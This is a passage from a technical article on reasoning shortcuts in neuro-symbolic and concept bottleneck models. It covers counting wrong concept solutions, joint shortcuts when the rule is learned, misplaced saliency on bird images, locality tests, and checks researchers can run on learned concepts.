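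*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) calls this a reasoning shortcut. The model fits the training labels as well as any model could, but its concepts are not the ones that produced the data. The mistake becomes dangerous when the rule changes. In the paper's example, an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency reuses the concepts and doesn't stop for pedestrians. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) points out that the explanations are wrong even before the rule changes, since the car reports a red light that isn't there.

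### Counting the wrong solutions

A small example shows how many shortcuts a task can have. Each image shows two bits, and the label is their exclusive-or (1 if the bits differ, 0 if they are the same). A network reads the bits, and a fixed rule computes the label from the network's reading. The training data contain all four combinations of bits.

If the network reads the two bits together, it can turn each combination into any pair with the right label:

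| True bits | Label | Readings that give the right label |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 or 1, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 or 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 or 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 or 1, 1 |

There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways to choose, all with perfect accuracy, but 15 of them get the bits wrong. One wrong solution assigns 0, 0 whenever the bits agree and 0, 1 whenever they differ, so its first bit is always 0.

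Suppose instead that each bit has its own network, which gets no information about the other bit. Each network can copy its bit, flip it, or always output 0 or always 1. A constant output can't work, because changing either bit changes the label. Flipping only one bit would make every label wrong. The two remaining solutions are to copy both bits, which is correct, or to flip both, which predicts every label correctly but gets both bits wrong. Labeling one bit in one image is enough to tell which solution the model has learned. The network that reads both bits together would need four such labels, one for each combination of bits, and each would halve the number of possible solutions.

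The general formula of Marconato and colleagues works the same way. If α turns the true concepts g into learned ones and β is the rule, it counts every α for which

β(α(g)) = β(g)

for all combinations g in the training data. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces the extra solutions to symmetries in the rule. Flipping both bits doesn't change their exclusive-or, just as adding 2 to each of two numbers doesn't change the remainder when their sum is divided by 4. A few concept labels can break such a symmetry. For handwritten digits, according to *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), one labelled image per digit is enough to single out the right solution.

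Processing the concepts separately also works well in practice, as long as the data are complete. Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of model until they had 30 of each with nearly perfect predictions. All of them had learned shortcuts on the parity of three bits, and between 83% and 100% had on the sum of two handwritten digits, but none did when the models processed the concepts separately.

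For the digits, correct sums require each digit to be read correctly. Only 0 + 0 gives 0, so both zeros must be read correctly. Then 0 + 7 = 7 fixes the reading of 7, and the other digits follow in the same way. For three bits, it matters whether the same network reads each one. Three different networks could flip two of the bits without changing the parity. A single network applied to each bit separately must flip all three or none, and flipping all three gives the wrong label.

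Shortcuts returned when the researchers next trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A model can then read 4 and 8 as 3 and 9, since both pairs add up to 12. Although the models processed the digits separately, their F1 score was at most 0.3% for the digits, compared with 85% to 99% for the sums.

Training on a second task with the same concepts can help a model learn the right ones. In another experiment with three pairs of digits, models that learned only the sums got essentially every digit wrong, but models that learned sums and products together scored at least 98% on the digits. A second task that rules out the same mistakes is harder to find for photographs of traffic. On real driving scenes with 21 concepts, a model scored 71% on the car's actions and 39% on the concepts. Training with concept labels raised the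 concept score to about 60% and lowered the action score to 68%.

### When the model also learns the rule

In these experiments, the designers supplied the rule. A concept bottleneck model usually has to learn its label predictor too, which leaves more room for error. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to this case.

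A model can be described as a pair, with α for the concepts and β for the label predictor. The pair has the "intended semantics" if each learned concept matches one true concept, apart from order and a reversible relabelling, and β undoes the reordering and relabelling before applying the true rule. Any other pair that fits the training data perfectly is a joint reasoning shortcut.

Suppose the model in the exclusive-or example reads both bits together and can also learn any rule for combining its two readings. There are 16 possible rules, and 168 pairs of a reading and a rule fit the data. Only eight have the intended semantics (two orders, times four ways to flip the bits), so there are 160 joint shortcuts, compared with 15 ordinary ones. In one of them, the network itself computes the answer and stores it as the first "bit", and the label predictor copies it.

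Flipping both bits no longer counts as a shortcut here, because the learned concepts don't have names yet.

For the task of predicting whether the sum of two digits from 0 to 4 is odd or even, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when the model learns the rule.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which training recovers both parts:

- The image determines the true concepts, and the true concepts determine the label.
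- The label predictor can't become more confident by hedging between two sets of concepts that lead to different answers.
- No joint shortcut that assigns definite concepts and labels fits the training data.
- Training finds the best possible fit.

The third condition matters most. The exclusive-or example meets it if each bit has its own network and all four combinations appear in the training data, but not if one combination is missing. In the paper's example, the model must again say whether the sum of two digits is odd, and the training pairs are even–even, odd–odd and odd–even. The rule "the first digit is odd and the second is even" fits all of these pairs but gives the wrong answer for every even–odd pair, even if the model reads the digits perfectly.

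The researchers tested this on three tasks, always processing each digit or object separately. The table shows F1 scores for a bottleneck model without concept labels. The last column is for a different model, which received the correct rule.

| Task | Answers | Concepts | Learned rule | Concepts, rule supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Whether the sum is odd | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
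| Class of a 3D scene | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The first task provably has no joint shortcuts, and the model recovered both the digits and the rule. On the other two tasks, the model gave good answers using mostly wrong concepts, and giving it the rule helped only a little.

They then trained a bottleneck model without any even–odd pairs. It scored 0.99 on familiar combinations and 0.01 on even–odd pairs, as expected if it had learned the simpler rule. Training the label predictor on true concepts and their answers left the even–odd score at 0.01. Providing labels for all the concepts instead raised it to 0.40, and using both kinds of supervision raised it to 0.97. Even with both, the learned rule scored only 0.69 on the unseen pairs when the researchers gave it the true digits, with large differences between runs.

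Three cheaper alternatives to concept labels did little on the task with odd and even sums. The researchers tried making the model reconstruct the image, spread its predictions evenly over the digits, or treat altered copies of an image alike. None of these, even in combination, improved the concepts or the rule beyond what concept labels achieved. Treating altered copies alike did usefully stop the model from merging different digits into one concept, but the model could still match a concept to the wrong digit.

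### The right concept from the wrong part of the image

Concept labels are the most dependable protection against shortcuts, but a model can match every label and still use the wrong part of the image. For example, it might predict "black wing" from the beak.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used saliency maps to look for this problem. In bottleneck models trained on the CUB bird photographs, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. This happened whether or not the researchers trained the concept and species predictors together.

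Misplaced saliency maps are a separate problem from concept leakage. On knee X-rays, a jointly trained model with a single concept predicted the arthritis grade with an error of 0.44. The concept's true value allowed an error of only about 0.80, so the variable must have carried extra information. Separate training gave an error of 0.79, with no sign of leakage, yet on the bird images it produced equally misplaced saliency maps. The maps are imperfect evidence, since the researchers suspect that existing saliency methods may not suit bottleneck models.

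The class-level bird labels are a likely cause. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues tested this in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024), using pictures of three playing cards. The concepts were the cards, and the task was to name the poker hand. In two versions of the dataset, many combinations of cards could form the same hand. In a third, each hand always had the same three cards, which imitates class-level labels.

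Concept accuracy was above 99.9% in all three versions. With varied combinations, the correct card usually received 70% to 80% of the positive relevance in the saliency maps. With fixed combinations, most cards received much less. The two and four of hearts, for example, appeared only together, in the straight flush, so the model could identify either card from the other. The four of clubs appeared in two different hands, and the model learned to use the correct card.

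The results for chest X-rays were less clear. With labels for each image, the maps at least differed between concepts, while with class-level labels they highlighted nearly the same area for every concept. But even the best concepts had less than 40% of their relevance in the areas radiologists had marked. Class-level labels did better for some concepts, though a model whose maps always highlight the lungs will score well on any concept located there.

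*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence about the birds. The class-level labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs only 82% of the time. A model that predicted only what each photograph shows should therefore match the class-level labels at about that rate, but standard models match them about 95% of the time. Annotators' mistakes explain part of the gap. The rest suggests that the models recognise the species and fill in its typical attributes.

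The researchers also built a model that computes each concept score from a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so they could see which part of the image produced the score. When the model was trained on class-level labels, the strongest patch was near the right place for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model often used the head to predict the colour of the body, wings or tail. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts, but those for tails and legs were still below 10%.

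### Changing the rest of the image

Another way to test a model is to change parts of the image that should not matter. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2024) defines a model as respecting locality if it predicts each concept only from the region that shows it. The paper uses three tests, ordered from the most artificial change to the most natural.

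The harshest test keeps the relevant region fixed and searches for whatever change elsewhere most affects the prediction. If g(x)ⱼ is the predicted probability of concept j for image x, the score is

max |g(x′)ⱼ − g(x)ⱼ|,

averaged over the concepts, where x′ may be any image that agrees with x in the relevant region. The researchers used drawings with a triangle or a square at each position, chosen independently, so one shape gave no information about another. Every model predicted the concepts perfectly, but the score was at least 0.4 for all of them and above 0.9 for those with seven layers. Deeper convolutional networks did worse even with the same number of parameters, although this pattern didn't hold for simpler, fully connected networks.

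These scores show that changes outside the region can alter a prediction, but not that the model normally relies on that area, because carefully chosen pixel changes can fool most neural networks.

The most natural test compares real images that share one concept but differ in others, and measures the largest change in the prediction of the shared concept. For drawings with eight shapes, this change was only 0.06 after training on half of the possible combinations, and more varied training data reduced it on every dataset. The test is harder to interpret for photographs, because two birds labelled "black wing" can have wings that look different.

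The third test covers either the relevant part of a photograph or an unrelated part. A model that uses the right evidence should respond much more to the first. These are the average changes in the predicted probability for CUB and for COCO, a collection of everyday scenes:

| Model | Birds, relevant part | Birds, unrelated part | Scenes, relevant part | Scenes, unrelated part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
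| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Label-free | 0.053 | 0.052 | – | – |
| Concept embedding | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Probabilistic | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

For birds, it made almost no difference which part the researchers covered. Even with the tail completely hidden, the model would still predict its colour.

Raman and colleagues recommend concept embedding models and probabilistic ones, which represent each concept as a bell-shaped distribution, partly because they did better on the harshest test (0.72 and 0.64, compared with 1.00). The table gives little support for concept embedding models, because their predictions hardly change in response to anything, even the removal of the concept itself. Saralajew and colleagues found the same when they blurred the relevant part of a bird. The model's concept probability fell by 0.034 on average, and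 by half as much when they blurred a random area. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, and users could learn little from the concept scores about why it had changed.

Impurity scores, which measure whether one concept's variable reveals another concept, do not detect this problem because they are calculated by comparing predictions with true concepts on ordinary images, without changing the images to find out where the predictions came from. Among the models trained on drawings, the oracle score stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 and the niche score between 0.41 and 0.47. Neither range suggests impurity, yet results on the harshest test varied widely.

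Concept accuracy misses it too, because related concepts can stand in for one another. Raman and colleagues give a bound for this. Suppose there are s clues from other concepts, each of which is present in at least a share b of images and, when present, gives the right value with an error of at most a. One can then predict the concept without looking at it, with an error of at most

a + (1 − b)ˢ.

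With five clues, a = 0.05 and b = 0.5, this is 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08. However, the proof multiplies the probabilities as if the clues occurred independently, an assumption the theorem doesn't state. If the five clues always appear together, half of the images contain none of them, and the error can be much larger.

Training can correct the problem if someone marks where the concepts are in the images. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to find its evidence in the marked regions and to respond when those regions are disturbed. On the birds, the model located 98% of concepts correctly. Without this extra training, it located only 18%, although species accuracy was about the same and concept precision was slightly higher (32.8 rather than 32.0). With regions marked in just 5% of the training images, the model outperformed twelve other bottleneck models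 on all six datasets with known regions. The score is lenient, because a prediction counts as correct if a box around its strongest evidence, covering about 16% of the image, touches the region. But the other models were scored the same way and still did much worse.

### Three checks, in order

Researchers can compare the learned concepts with concept labels not used in training. These labels should describe individual images, not classes. Even a few labeled images can reveal a swap, as with the model that flips both bits, which gets every bit wrong even though all its answers are right. Listing which concepts the model confuses also helps, since an average score can hide that it has merged two rare concepts. If the learned concepts have no names, researchers should use one set of labels to match them to human concepts and another to score them.

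Researchers can remove whole combinations of factors, such as all even–odd pairs, from the training data and test the network on them. A random split doesn't work because the same combinations end up in both the training and test sets. If the concept predictions remain accurate but the final answers don't, the label predictor has learned the wrong rule. If the concept predictions also fail, the network was probably inferring some concepts from others.

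To test whether a concept prediction depends on the right part of the image, researchers can blur or replace a patch that is irrelevant to the concept, then do the same to a relevant patch of equal size. The prediction should stay the same in the first case and become less certain in the second. The second comparison is necessary because a score that never changes would pass the first. If a model still confidently predicts "red tail" when a bird's tail is hidden, the prediction is a guess based on the rest of the bird.

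This test comes last because it requires knowing which region is relevant. If a variable called "pedestrian" actually responds to red lights, covering the pedestrians will have no effect, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the network detects pedestrians from the wrong part of the image.
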